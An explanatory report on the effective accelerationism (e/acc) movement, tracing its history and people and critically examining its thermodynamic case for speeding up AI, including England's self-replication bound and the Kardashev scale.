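# Effective accelerationism's belief in a thermodynamic purpose, and what it does to arguments about AI risk

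## What is effective accelerationism, and where did it come from?

Effective accelerationism, usually shortened to e/acc and pronounced "ee-ack", is a technology movement that began on Twitter and the newsletter platform Substack in 2022. Its supporters want companies and researchers to develop technology, above all artificial intelligence, as fast as they can, and they oppose most attempts by governments to slow or steer that work. Plenty of people in the technology industry hold some version of this view for ordinary reasons, such as economic growth. The movement's founders gave a stranger reason. They wrote that life, markets and AI all serve a tendency of the universe to capture energy and dissipate it, and that people should help this tendency along. Their measure of progress is the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the power they use. "Thermodynamic teleology" is a convenient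 name for the belief underneath, that the physics of energy and entropy gives the universe a direction which people ought to serve. (Teleology is explanation by purposes. The phrase is not the founders' own.)

### How the movement began

In her winter 2024 essay *Tech Strikes Back*, published in The New Atlantis, Nadia Asparouhova traces effective accelerationism (e/acc) to the early pandemic, when a handful of people, many of them employees of large technology companies, began meeting on Twitter Spaces, an audio chat service. They used pseudonyms to avoid trouble at work. The founders gave their own account in a March 2023 conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). One of them, bayeslord, recalled rooms of five to twenty people at three or four in the morning who discovered that they shared a set of beliefs and "put a joke label on it". Another,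 known as Beff Jezos, said that the group had decided to troll effective altruism, then a popular movement, and that he thought someone nicknamed Zesty had come up with the name.

Jezos announced e/acc in May 2022, in a tweet that he later admitted was a bit of a "shitpost". The same month, four pseudonymous authors (@BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle) published the movement's earliest known text, a newsletter. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), published on July 10, is more important. It derives the movement's programme from thermodynamics in a few dozen bullet points. Jezos and bayeslord described these as quickly put together and referred readers to an "original post by Swarthy", so other people also contributed to the first version.

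According to bayeslord, the founders were busy and didn't want to write 50,000-word rebuttals to every critic, so they published bare principles and let sympathetic readers fill in the rest. This gave opponents less to attack, an effect he called unintentional. The brevity still makes the reasoning hard to evaluate, because readers have to piece it together from bullet points, tweets and podcast interviews.

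In 2023 the label spread to people with far more influence than its inventors. In the March conversation the investor Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". He said that the West had stagnated since the 1970s, that people had missed out on enormous gains in welfare as a result, and that politics turns vicious when there is no growth to share. He asked whether that was e/acc, and Jezos replied, "Nailed it." Andreessen had not mentioned thermodynamics, and Jezos did not add it. So from early on a belief in growth was enough to count as e/acc, and using the tag did not imply belief in the cosmology of the *Notes*.

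By September, Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles (The Irish Times, 2023). Asparouhova lists other endorsers, including Jim O'Neill, a science investor and former US official. In October, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) expressed the same attitude at greater length. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November, Lichtenberg (2023) described Andreessen's posts about it as the e/acc equivalent of "I told you so".

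On December 1, Baker-White (2023) identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google, in the Forbes article *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?*. A voice analysis by a media forensics centre at the University of Colorado Denver supported the match. Verdon had not wanted to be identified. Baker-White reported that several dozen well-known Silicon Valley figures had by then begun to align themselves with the movement. It called itself leaderless, though Studio Dirt noted that its most recognisable figure had 67,100 Twitter followers.

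Verdon started e/acc at about the time he was founding Extropic, a company that designs chips for AI. In AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos*, he describes the movement as an extra mission alongside that work. He argues that if engineers attend only to the technology, other people will shape the culture, which determines what technology people buy or vote for.

### Effective altruism and catastrophe claims

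The first half of the name is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Much of effective altruists' work, such as funding malaria nets, has nothing to do with AI. E/acc's quarrel is with those who fear that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the mental work people can do, could end in disaster. Jezos and bayeslord call them the "anti-AGI factions of EA".

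In this report, a catastrophe claim is a claim that advanced AI could kill, permanently disempower or otherwise ruin humanity. Some people who make such claims think disaster is close to certain, while others think it unlikely but too grave to ignore, so a good reply to the first group may not answer the second. E/acc blurs this distinction by calling anyone who makes a catastrophe claim a "doomer" and anyone who wants slower development, whatever their reasons, a "decel" (for "decelerationist").

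For years, claims that AI could cause a catastrophe came mostly from a small circle. Asparouhova traces them to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the readers of LessWrong. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute, which turned to these risks in 2005, and LessWrong is a forum that grew out of his blog. The claims spread more widely in 2023, soon after the success of ChatGPT. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work for at least six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than a thousand people initially signed it, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Elon Musk. In May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI" published by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit.

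Some of the people building the most advanced systems had also begun to warn about them in public. Asparouhova thinks e/acc was really reacting to this, because its supporters found it strange and disheartening to see technologists so timid about their own work. Allegiances were loose, though. Musk signed the pause letter but also praised Jezos's memes with a row of flame emojis.

The founders also had a political worry. In the diyhpl.us transcript, bayeslord recalls reading a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", and taking it as a recommendation for world government and a global panopticon with predictive policing. He admits he is paraphrasing heavily. Bostrom's argument is about what it would take to stabilise civilisation if some invention made mass destruction easy. At the same time, bayeslord watched Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire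 and the best-known donor to effective altruism, gain influence in politics. He began to think controls on AI might arrive quickly, and he didn't want to live in a panopticon.

In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, describes both philosophies as a thin veneer over the impulses Silicon Valley has always had. That may well be true of many people who adopt the labels, but it doesn't settle which camp is right about AI, and the two camps want opposite things from policymakers.

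### Nick Land and techno-capital

The second half of the name is older. In the 1990s Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick in England, led a group of academics and students who mixed French theory with science fiction and dance music. They took up a suggestion from Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had wondered in 1972 whether the revolutionary path might be to push the market process further instead of withdrawing from it. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the word "accelerationism" for this family of ideas in 2010. (Far-right extremists who hope to hasten the collapse of society use the same word, in a separate sense.)

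Land's central idea is techno-capital, meaning technology and markets seen as one self-reinforcing process. Profit pays for better machines, which ruin competitors who lack them and bring in more profit to spend on still better machines. Nobody has to intend the outcome, and anyone who opts out loses their place to a rival. People take part as workers, customers and inventors, but only as long as the process depends on them, and Land expects it to one day produce machine intelligence that can do without them. He does not treat this as a warning. In a June 2026 essay discussed in Science and Culture's *"Accelerating" Toward a Post-Human Future, and Loving It* (2026), the philosopher Vincent Lê presents Land's thought as an attack on human narcissism, in which capitalism serves "the human species' extinction" and the creation of an artificial superintelligence.

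The founders of e/acc made this into an optimistic movement mainly by keeping Land's mechanism but judging its outcome to be good. Jezos and bayeslord credit him with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and they look forward to the "technocapital singularity" towards which they think the process is heading. They describe a larger, smarter, conscious civilisation spreading to the stars, and say that getting there follows the "will of the universe". E/acc also presents engineers as heroes, whereas Land treats humans as raw material. Verdon has said that he set out to invent an ideology that would make engineers heroes because he saw talented colleagues at large companies learning to hate their own work.

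But the bleak part remained. The *Notes* declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and say that intelligence will have to move out of biological bodies to reach the stars. Readers who know e/acc only from its jokes and its enthusiasm for nuclear power may never come across these claims.

Writers who know the older accelerationism tend to see little of it in e/acc. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) calls e/acc "rubbish" and a rebranding of free-market optimism for the age of AI. Lê also holds that Land's ideas differ radically from what is now called accelerationism, although Land himself has expressed support for e/acc. The charge of rebranding fits Andreessen, whose manifesto Xenogothic was discussing, but it fits e/acc's founders less well, because they adopted Land's account of capital and his indifference to whether future minds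 are human.

### Where the movement stands in late 2026

Verdon is still e/acc's public face. The physicist Steve Hsu introduces him as the movement's founder in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 podcast interview that covers AI doom, e/acc's physics and the debate over a pause. Hsu recorded the interview for *Machine God*, a documentary he made with John Greer and Lei Huang. The three filmmakers discussed the film that September in Manifold's *Machine God*, where their topics included techno-capital, a plea for a pause and the reasons to slow AI down. Land's vocabulary now appears alongside arguments for a pause, the policy e/acc exists to oppose. Hsu's guest in Manifold's *China, Acceleration, and Nick Land*, from March 2026, wrote his doctoral dissertation on Land and works as an editor for an AI safety organisation.

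In American politics, e/acc has more sympathisers than members. After Donald Trump won the 2024 presidential election, Mark Pincus, founder of the games company Zynga, invoked effective accelerationism by name, and other technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation. Andreessen had already moved to the Republicans. Science and Culture, citing Lê, gives his reason as the Democratic administration's attempt to dictate terms to Silicon Valley. The investor Joe Lonsdale is also sympathetic, and in notes to his interview with Verdon he calls e/acc an antidote to decades of dystopian science fiction. But the right is divided. In August 2025, NonZero Newsletter (2025) recorded a conversation with Joe Allen, a populist-right critic of transhumanism, about the backlash against technology companies among Trump's supporters and the conservative case for regulating AI.

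People now use the word more loosely. *The Accelerationists* (November 2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, groups Verdon with Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. *Acceleraționismul, noua religie a modernității*, a blog post from the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that was in circulation in October 2026, treats e/acc as a new religion. Homeland Security News Wire's *Accelerationism and the ‘Post-Labor’ Dystopia*, also from late 2026, includes Silicon Valley's accelerationists in an article about extremism and reports that critics call them "tech-fascists". Most of this is commentary by outsiders, much of it hostile. It is good evidence that people still argue about the label, but we can't infer much from it about how many engineers would still put the label in a profile.

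### Entropy, the second law and free energy

The founders' argument relies on some physics, though a person can support deregulation without it. Understanding most of that physics requires three terms, which we can explain using a cup of coffee at 80 °C left in a room at 20 °C.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what we observe. When we see a hot cup of coffee in a cool room, the molecules could be sharing their energy in an enormous number of ways that would all look the same to us. If *W* is that number, the entropy is *S* = *k* ln *W*, where *k* is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. There are vastly more ways to spread the energy through the cup and the room than to keep it concentrated in the cup, so as the molecules jostle at random, the energy spreads and the coffee cools.

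The second law of thermodynamics generalises this: in an isolated system, one that exchanges neither energy nor matter with anything else, entropy does not on average decrease. When a small amount of heat leaves an object, the object's entropy falls by that heat divided by its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The entropy of whatever receives the heat rises by the same amount of heat divided by the receiver's own temperature. Suppose 1,000 joules pass from the coffee (353 kelvin) to the room (293 kelvin), too little to change either temperature much. The coffee loses about 2.83 joules per kelvin of entropy and the room gains about 3.41, so the total rises by about 0.58.

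Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. While the coffee is hot, an engine could run on the temperature difference between it and the room, and an ideal engine could get about 170 joules of work out of those 1,000. Once the coffee has cooled to room temperature, the engine can get no work from it. All the energy is still in the room, but the free energy is gone. The amount lost, 170 joules, equals the entropy produced multiplied by the room's temperature. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's "variational free energy" is a different quantity, which measures how badly a model fits its data.

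A cup on a hot plate stays at 80 °C for as long as electricity flows in and heat flows out, while the entropy of the room keeps rising. A living body stays organised in much the same way, by taking in food and giving off heat, so life breaks no law of physics. Jezos and bayeslord go much further. Citing the physicist Jeremy England, they assert that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into more entropy.

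## How does it get from thermodynamics to a purpose?

The bullet points in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* run in a definite order, and most of them fit into six steps.

1. Matter adapts so as to capture energy and dissipate it. The founders call this dissipative adaptation, after Jeremy England's hypothesis, and write that the universe "exponentially favors (in terms of probability of existence/occurrence)" futures in which it happens. "Exponentially" means that each extra unit of dissipated energy multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. If one unit makes a future ten times likelier, three units make it a thousand times likelier. This is a claim in physics, and it's true or false whatever anyone thinks about AI.

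2. Evolution is "a special case of this principle". More organisms use up more free energy, so the founders think the physics explains why living things reproduce. They offer this as physics too, but it depends on a biological claim they don't argue for, that natural selection rewards using more energy. Selection rewards leaving more descendants, and sometimes thrift is the way to do that. A bacterium that can divide on half the usual food will do well in a famine.

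3. Intelligence is "a smaller timescale specialization of this adaptation principle". Evolution takes generations to fit a species to its surroundings, while an animal with a brain can learn where the food is in an afternoon. At this point the argument becomes an analogy. Evolution and learning both keep what works and drop what doesn't, but the founders don't derive learning from the equations behind step 1.

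4. States, corporations and other groups are "meta-organisms", wholes that emerge from many agents and compete for resources. This is also an analogy, and a loose one. A company can merge with a rival or live for years on government bailouts, and no animal can do either.

5. "Capitalism is hence a form of intelligence". Competition moves resources to whichever groups are useful to civilisation as a whole, so the founders treat the market as civilisation's way of thinking. This is a third analogy, despite the "hence".

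6. People should "help its acceleration rather than attempt to decelerate it", and so follow the "will of the universe". This is a value judgement. It is also the only step that asks anyone to do anything.

So at most two of the six steps are physics. Someone who likes markets for ordinary reasons, as Andreessen did in the 2023 conversation, doesn't need any of the first four steps.

### Capitalism as a form of intelligence

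Step 5 has the most detailed support. A company that finds a use for something its rivals ignored makes a profit and can buy more of it, while one that wastes what it has goes bankrupt and others buy its equipment. The economy as a whole gets better at using resources without anyone having to understand why. The founders argue that a central planner works from crude models of a chaotic system, that information degrades on its way up the hierarchy, and that one corrupt office at the top can spoil everything beneath it.

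Jezos and bayeslord add a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher. As they state it, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. For example, suppose half of an economy's capital sits in firms that grow by 10% a year and half in firms that don't grow at all, so average growth is 5%. After a year the growing firms own about 52.4% of the capital, and average growth has risen to 5.24% although no single firm has improved. If every firm had grown at 5%, the average would have stayed at 5%. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress by making firms more alike.

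Selection increases whatever grows, so a firm that grows by dumping waste in a river counts as fit. Selection among firms also relies on failures staying local, so that a bankrupt firm's capital passes to a better one. A failure that wiped everyone out would leave nothing to select from. Fisher's theorem concerns variation that organisms inherit, which has no exact counterpart in companies.

In the July 2026 Manifold interview, Verdon (the man behind the Jezos account) made a stronger claim about capitalism, calling capitalism "literally equivalent to an artificial intelligence algorithm". He didn't say which algorithm. The comparison is reasonable if it means that markets search for solutions and reinforce the profitable ones. But any search algorithm has an objective, and a market's objective is roughly whatever people with money will buy. Steps 1 to 4 concern energy and survival, and they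 don't guarantee that customers will pay for either.

His politics, however, have become milder. He told Manifold that he used to want pure decentralisation but now thinks some balance is right. He argued that because only a few bits of information can reach the top of a hierarchy, only a few bits of control should come back down. His example was the US Federal Reserve, which makes one choice for the whole economy and leaves the rest to companies. He would eventually accept some AI regulation of this kind, but for now he prefers none.

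### How "favours" changes its meaning

In step 1, the founders define "favors" with unusual care. They mean that the universe makes a future probable. That alone is no reason to bring the future about, just as damp makes mould probable without giving anyone a reason to grow it.

The founders then move from what is likely, in step 1, to what the universe wants, and they give no argument for the change. A few lines later, they call having more entities that burn free energy faster "more optimal", putting the phrase in quotation marks themselves. By the middle of the list, they say hierarchies of control "should be" adapting at every scale, which is the first instruction in the text. They describe opponents of variance as acting "against the interests" of the system, and finally refer to the "will of the universe".

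They might reply that "will" is a metaphor, since they put it in quotation marks too and immediately explain it as a "thermodynamic bias". That is a fair defence of the physics. But a bias in this sense is just a probability, and the fact that an outcome is probable doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to favour it. Without the metaphor, step 6 needs other support, and whether it can have any is a question for ethics.

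What is favoured also changes. In Step 1 it is matter that turns more free energy into entropy, but in the sentence about the universe's will it is "greater and smarter civilizations" that convert free energy into "utility", a word the *Notes* never define. Burning down a forest releases a lot of free energy and makes a lot of entropy, but the founders presumably don't want that. They want energy to go to something worthwhile, and their view of what is worthwhile has to come from outside the physics.

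A second argument in the same text doesn't need a cosmic will. The founders write that an adaptive system will sooner or later outperform a static one. Verdon's 2026 slogan for this is "accelerate or die", meaning that those who hold back lose out to those who don't. This is advice about prudence, so it works only for people who already want to stay in the competition, and only if speed helps them survive. The two arguments are easy to confuse because both recommend acceleration.

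Similar slides turn up in writing by people with no stated link to e/acc. *Competition for Survival and the Law of Maximum Entropy Production*, a preprint from May 2026, starts from the hypothesis that systems take whichever path produces entropy fastest. It first suggests that technological progress "may reflect" a growing capacity to dissipate energy, but ends by declaring that climbing the Kardashev scale is "not optional or cultural" for any long-lived technological biosphere.

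*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, a March 2026 preprint, is closer to the founders' mistake. Within a few lines it uses both "nature favors", an ordinary phrase about which systems do well, and "physical imperatives of the universe". In the same passage, it claims that open systems evolve to maximise the dissipation of energy, then recommends advanced AI because it could radically reduce the heat that civilisation gives off. If maximum dissipation were an imperative, that reduction would be an argument against advanced AI.

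### Persistence, the 2026 version

By 2026 Verdon's central word had changed to "persistence", the continued existence of a pattern of matter or information. When Hsu asked him to define e/acc, he called it a framework, built up from physics, for describing what is good and moral, and he named persistence as the good.

He argues, roughly, that anything that lasts in a changing world has to anticipate the events that would destroy it, and that this takes more intelligence as the world gets more complicated. It also needs free energy to maintain itself and grow. So he proposes to judge a life form or a civilisation by how much energy it uses to maintain itself and how long it holds together. He told Manifold that he wants to maximise the "coherence time of civilization", and that the Kardashev scale is the measure of progress at that level.

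Verdon contrasted this with hedonic utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most pleasure and the least suffering. He says the theory is popular among effective altruists, though he isn't sure that all of them hold it. In his view, pleasure and pain are a "biased and noisy estimator" of persistence. Pain is a sign that an animal may be about to die, and the pain of a break-up is a sign that a person's chances of passing on their genes or ideas have fallen. But these signals can mislead, and someone who chases them directly ends up with slot machines, TikTok or drugs. He would rather maximise persistence itself.

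This is a decent account of why animals might have evolved to feel pain, but it doesn't follow that pain matters only as a warning. Doctors give morphine to dying patients even when the pain no longer warns of anything the patient could avoid. Verdon doesn't seem to hold this view consistently either. He told Manifold that suffering is "not even an objective thing" from the standpoint of physics, and a few minutes later he opposed controls on AI because they would cause a lot of suffering and oppression. His examples are also a problem for step 5, because competing companies built slot machines and TikTok for customers who were willing to give them money or attention.

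He told critics who find all this too indifferent to people that they were "yelling at Galileo" for replacing an Earth-centred picture of the heavens with a Sun-centred one. The founders had already made a similar comparison in the *Notes*, predicting that people would one day look back on a human-centred view of intelligence as we now look back on geocentrism. The comparison makes e/acc look good because everyone knows Galileo was right. But astronomers could settle that dispute by looking at the planets, and it's hard to say what observation would settle whether a human life matters more than an equally durable machine.

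Persistence also raises the question of what has to persist. Verdon approaches this through mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about one thing from another. He argues that humans will die out if they stay exactly as they are while the world changes, but that if they change fast enough to keep up, their descendants will share less and less information with today's humans. He expects every alternative to be tried: rapid biological change, perhaps with machines guiding the genetics, mergers with machines, and machines with no tie to humans at all. He says he is at peace with all of these. A reader who wants humanity to survive and one who only wants civilisation to survive could therefore both endorse "persistence" while meaning different things by it.

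When the argument moved from energy to persistence, its scientific authority changed too. The founders relied on England in 2022, but in 2026 Verdon relied mostly on Karl Friston, whose theory holds that living things survive by minimising a quantity called variational free energy, which roughly means avoiding surprise. Verdon said that Friston's work shows persistence to be "correlated" with capturing more free energy and burning it. This sounds more obvious than it is because two different quantities are both called free energy. Friston's concerns how well a model fits its data, and *A thermoinformational formulation for the description of neuropsychological systems* (2025) describes it as "not a thermodynamic potential". Organisms in Friston's theory also minimise variational free energy, whereas Verdon wants civilisation to capture as much thermodynamic free energy as possible.

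A link between the two is possible. A fox that predicts its surroundings well will probably catch more rabbits. But the link doesn't always hold. Some bacteria survive for decades as spores by shutting down their metabolism almost completely, and they would rank near the bottom on a measure of energy captured.

Verdon told Manifold that he had teamed up with people from Friston's lab and planned to set out his ideas in peer-reviewed papers. None seems to have appeared by early October 2026, but the interview came out only about three months earlier, so the delay doesn't indicate that the project has failed. For now, the framework exists mainly as bullet points and conversation.

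Between 2022 and 2026, Verdon named the good he was after and gave a reason for preferring it to pleasure. This improves his argument because readers now have a definite claim to disagree with. Dissipation, which came first in the *Notes*, has almost dropped out of the argument, and energy now matters for what it maintains. Verdon has also grown more confident. In 2022 the founders wrote of having "faith" in the process of adaptation, but he now calls progress "inevitable" and ties it to the second law of thermodynamics. Yet in the same interview he imagines a world government that stifles technology until an asteroid wipes everyone out. He seems to mean that progress will happen somewhere, with or without the people who resist it.

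### What the Kardashev scale counts

The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev devised his scale in 1964 while estimating how much power an extraterrestrial civilisation could put into a radio transmitter. His Type I was a civilisation at about the level of the Earth in his own day. Type II commanded the output of its star and Type III the output of its galaxy. Carl Sagan later spaced the types evenly, so that each step up means ten billion times more power. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses the standard modern form of Sagan's version:

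*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10

Here *P* is the civilisation's power in watts. The world's total energy supply in 2025 was 600.3 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Dividing by the 31.6 million seconds in a year gives about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, the logarithm of which is 13.28. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives *K* = 0.73 for today's civilisation.

Because the scale is logarithmic, doubling the world's energy use would raise *K* by only 0.03. Gurses estimates that data centres, including the fuel used to generate their electricity, account for about 0.7% of the world's total energy supply. Switching them all off would lower *K* by about 0.0003. The machines that e/acc most wants to build have so far barely raised its own measure of progress, though its supporters would say that the gains will come later, when AI helps to solve problems such as nuclear fusion.

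Steady growth covers the distance surprisingly fast all the same. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, some 21 trillion times what humanity uses. If energy use grew by 3% a year, the number of years needed to match the Sun would be

ln(4 × 10²⁶ / 1.9 × 10¹³) / ln(1.03) ≈ 30.7 / 0.0296 ≈ 1,040.

That is about as long as the time from the early Middle Ages to now. Kardashev assumed growth of 1% a year and, according to Universe Today's *Resolving the Kardashev's Conundrum Using a Bitcoin-Inspired Metric*, expected humanity to reach Type II in roughly 3,200 years. Actual growth has been faster, averaging about 2.6% a year from his 1964 estimate of 4 × 10¹² watts to the 2025 figure.

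The same arithmetic shows that the trend can't last. Another 860 years at 3% would take civilisation from the output of the Sun to the output of the whole galaxy, but the galaxy is around 100,000 light-years across, and nothing could spread through it in that time. Tushnet's *What Happens to a Power Fantasy Deferred?* quotes the writer Adam Becker's point that at today's rate of growth we would need all the energy of all the stars in the observable universe in 3,700 years. Civilisation could still become much larger, but its growth has to slow down at some point for reasons no policy can change, so growth at a constant rate can't be a law of nature.

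A more basic problem with using *K* to measure what is good is that it "counts every watt regardless of its use", in Gurses's words. A hospital and a furnace left running in an empty building add the same amount to *K* if they draw the same power. *K* would also be the same whether one family owned every power station or ownership was shared.

*K* doesn't measure efficiency either, which is odd for Verdon in particular, because his company aims to get 10,000 times more intelligence out of each watt. If it succeeded and nobody used more power, *K* wouldn't change. He seems aware of this. Towards the end of the Manifold interview he proposed multiplying a civilisation's power by its intelligence per watt, and called the product, its total intelligence, "the ultimate good". Earlier he had treated persistence as the good. He appears to think that intelligence and persistence always rise together,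 but an intelligent civilisation could build something that destroyed it.

*K* also doesn't measure whether anyone is there to enjoy the result. Hsu described to Manifold listeners aliens who visit the solar system twice. On the first visit they find an ape-like creature that has built some cities and sent a probe or two into deep space. On the second they find something capturing half the Sun's energy and launching fleets of ships. The aliens are impressed, though they haven't asked whether the builders feel anything. Verdon agreed that this fairly described e/acc's goal.

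The founders replied to this worry in 2022. The *Notes* say there is no need to fear "zombie" intelligence, meaning systems that act cleverly but experience nothing, because conscious systems would outcompete them. They don't explain why consciousness would be an advantage. Elsewhere in the list, the founders suppose that consciousness appears once intelligence reaches a certain scale, which would leave no highly intelligent zombies to outcompete. Both claims might be true, but neither comes from thermodynamics. If both are false, a civilisation of machines could reach Type II without any conscious members and score the same as a conscious one.

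## Does the physics support it?

The whole argument rests on dissipative adaptation, which Jezos and bayeslord say in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is "derived from the Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". They have the name slightly wrong, since the fluctuation-dissipation theorem is an older result about systems close to equilibrium. Laboratory experiments have confirmed the theorem they mean, and Jeremy England used it to work out the least entropy that a living thing must produce when it copies itself. That minimum doesn't imply a preference for producing more entropy.

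### The Crooks fluctuation theorem

Gavin Crooks, in *Entropy production fluctuation theorem and the nonequilibrium work relation*, gives the example of a gas in a cylinder with a movable piston. The walls let heat through to surroundings that stay at one temperature. Suppose someone pushes the piston in at a steady speed, and does this many times, always starting with the gas at rest. The molecules are never in quite the same places, so each run takes a slightly different amount of work and produces a slightly different amount of entropy. Then the experimenter does the reverse, starting with the gas at the smaller volume and pulling the piston out at the same speed. The two sets of results obey this rule:

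*P*(+ω in the forward process) / *P*(−ω in the reverse process) = exp(ω)

Here ω is the entropy produced in a run, divided by the constant *k*. The top of the fraction is the probability that a compression produces that much entropy. The bottom is the probability that an expansion reduces entropy by the same amount. The top is about 2.7 times the bottom when ω is 1, and about 22,000 times the bottom when ω is 10.

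Everyday amounts of entropy are enormous in these units. The 1,000 joules that passed from the hot coffee to the room produced 0.58 joules per kelvin, or about 4 × 10²² units, so nobody will ever see the heat flow back. For a single molecule, the amounts are small enough to test. In *Verification of the Crooks fluctuation theorem*, researchers used optical tweezers, which hold tiny objects with a laser, to pull folded pieces of RNA open and let them refold. The work they measured in the two directions matched the theorem.

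The theorem holds only if the surroundings stay at a constant temperature, the microscopic motions are reversible, and the process begins in equilibrium or in a suitably symmetric steady state. Within those limits, it holds however violently someone drives the system, which is rare in this branch of physics. *What is a Fluctuation Theorem?* (2026) explains that a closely related result by Christopher Jarzynski lets experimenters measure the difference in free energy between two equilibrium states from a process far from equilibrium.

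But the theorem compares a process only with its own reversal, not with other processes, and it doesn't determine whether any of them will happen. In *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015), the mathematical physicist David Ruelle gives a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen at room temperature as an example of a long-lived state. Turning the mixture into water would release a lot of heat and entropy would rise sharply, but without a spark the gases stay as they are. The speed of a reaction depends on the details of its chemistry, and the fact that it would produce a lot of entropy doesn't remove the obstacles to it.

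### England's minimum cost of a copy

England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, derived a lower limit on the heat released when a living thing is copied. The limit depends on how fast the thing grows, how durable it is and how its internal entropy changes.

He begins with two conditions that an observer could recognise, such as "one bacterium in a broth" and "two bacteria in a broth". Each covers a huge number of microscopic arrangements. He then adds up the microscopic rule over all the routes between them. The result is that the entropy produced on the way from one bacterium to two must be at least the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of going forward divided by the probability of going back. If copies form at a rate *g*, and each new copy falls back into its ingredients at a rate δ, this becomes

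β*q* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g* / δ)

where β*q* is the heat released divided by the temperature, in natural units, and Δ*s* is the change in internal entropy. For example, a thing that copies itself a thousand times faster than it reverts must produce at least ln(1,000), or about 6.9 units of entropy, for each copy.

England tried this first on a strand of RNA that copies itself in about an hour and would take about four years to break down in water. The minimum heat came to 7 kilocalories per mole, and the actual reaction releases about 10. DNA is much tougher, with a lifetime of around 30 million years, so copying it at the same speed by the same reaction would cost at least 16. The reaction doesn't release that much, so thermodynamics forbids it. (Living cells copy DNA far faster than this, but they use enzymes that change both the forward and the backward reaction.)

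The calculation is harder for a bacterium. *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in a rich broth, but nobody can measure the chance that two cells turn back into one cell and its food. England instead estimated the chance of a more likely event, in which all the peptide bonds in a cell, the links that hold its proteins together, break by themselves. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these bonds, and each lasts about 600 years.

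A growing cell keeps adding bonds, so it is most likely to fall apart completely if it does so quickly, within about a minute. The chance that any one bond breaks in a given minute is roughly 1 in 300 million. The natural logarithm of 300 million is about 20, and the bonds added during that minute bring the total to about 21 units for each original bond. England doubles this because the other cell keeps growing in the meantime. He argues that the most likely way back to one healthy cell is for the survivor to divide and for one of its daughters to fall apart too. That makes 42 units per bond, or 6.7 × 10¹⁰ for the cell.

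The bacterium's measured heat output is 220 units per bond, less than six times the minimum. England told MIT News that this was "relatively close to the maximum efficiency". The ratio depends on how one models the bacterium's disintegration, which nobody will ever witness. An earlier version of the paper, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), modeled it differently and got less than three times the minimum. Either way, England found it remarkable how little heat the bacterium wastes, which makes his work an odd starting point for a philosophy of increasing dissipation.

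One passage does come close to the founders' claim. Rearranging the inequality gives the fastest growth that a given cost allows:

maximum *g* = δ × exp(β*q* + Δ*s*)

England concludes that, of two otherwise identical replicators, the one that dissipates more heat "has the potential to grow accordingly faster". Dissipating more heat raises the limit on a replicator's growth rate, but this doesn't speed up replicators that are already growing far below the limit, as bacteria are. England thinks the second law might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat. It grows more slowly because it needs time to assemble its proteins, among other things.

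The same formula is awkward for Verdon's later emphasis on persistence. If δ halves, so that copies last twice as long, the maximum growth rate for the same entropy production also halves. England points out that a replicator can outgrow similar ones by being simpler and falling apart sooner. He also warns that the comparison becomes too weak when the competitors are as different as a virus and a rabbit, and corporations and states differ from bacteria much more than that.

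### Does the bound apply to living things?

Ruelle rederived England's general relation without assuming random motion, found a version that also covers quantum systems, and judged that both rest on "serious physical ideas". He added that the biological part deserved more scrutiny. Kolchinsky (2024) examined that part in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*.

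Kolchinsky objects that δ, the decay rate in the derivation, is the rate at which a copy turns back into the exact ingredients it came from. Bacteria instead die and leave debris, a separate process with its own chemistry, so thermodynamics doesn't link their death rate to the entropy that copying produces. When Kolchinsky puts in the observed death rate, about 5 in 10,000 per generation, the inequality requires a dividing cell to produce at least 7.6 units of entropy. That is less than the 20 or so units produced by splitting one molecule of ATP, the cell's everyday fuel. The real cell produces about 330 billion units.

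England knew that his decay rates were stand-ins for the rate at which a copy turns back into its original ingredients. He assumed this reversal would be slower than ordinary breakdown, so the bound would be weaker but still valid. Kolchinsky replies that this assumption can fail. RNA takes years to break down in water, but with enough of the right by-product present, its copying reaction can run backwards at about a minute per link.

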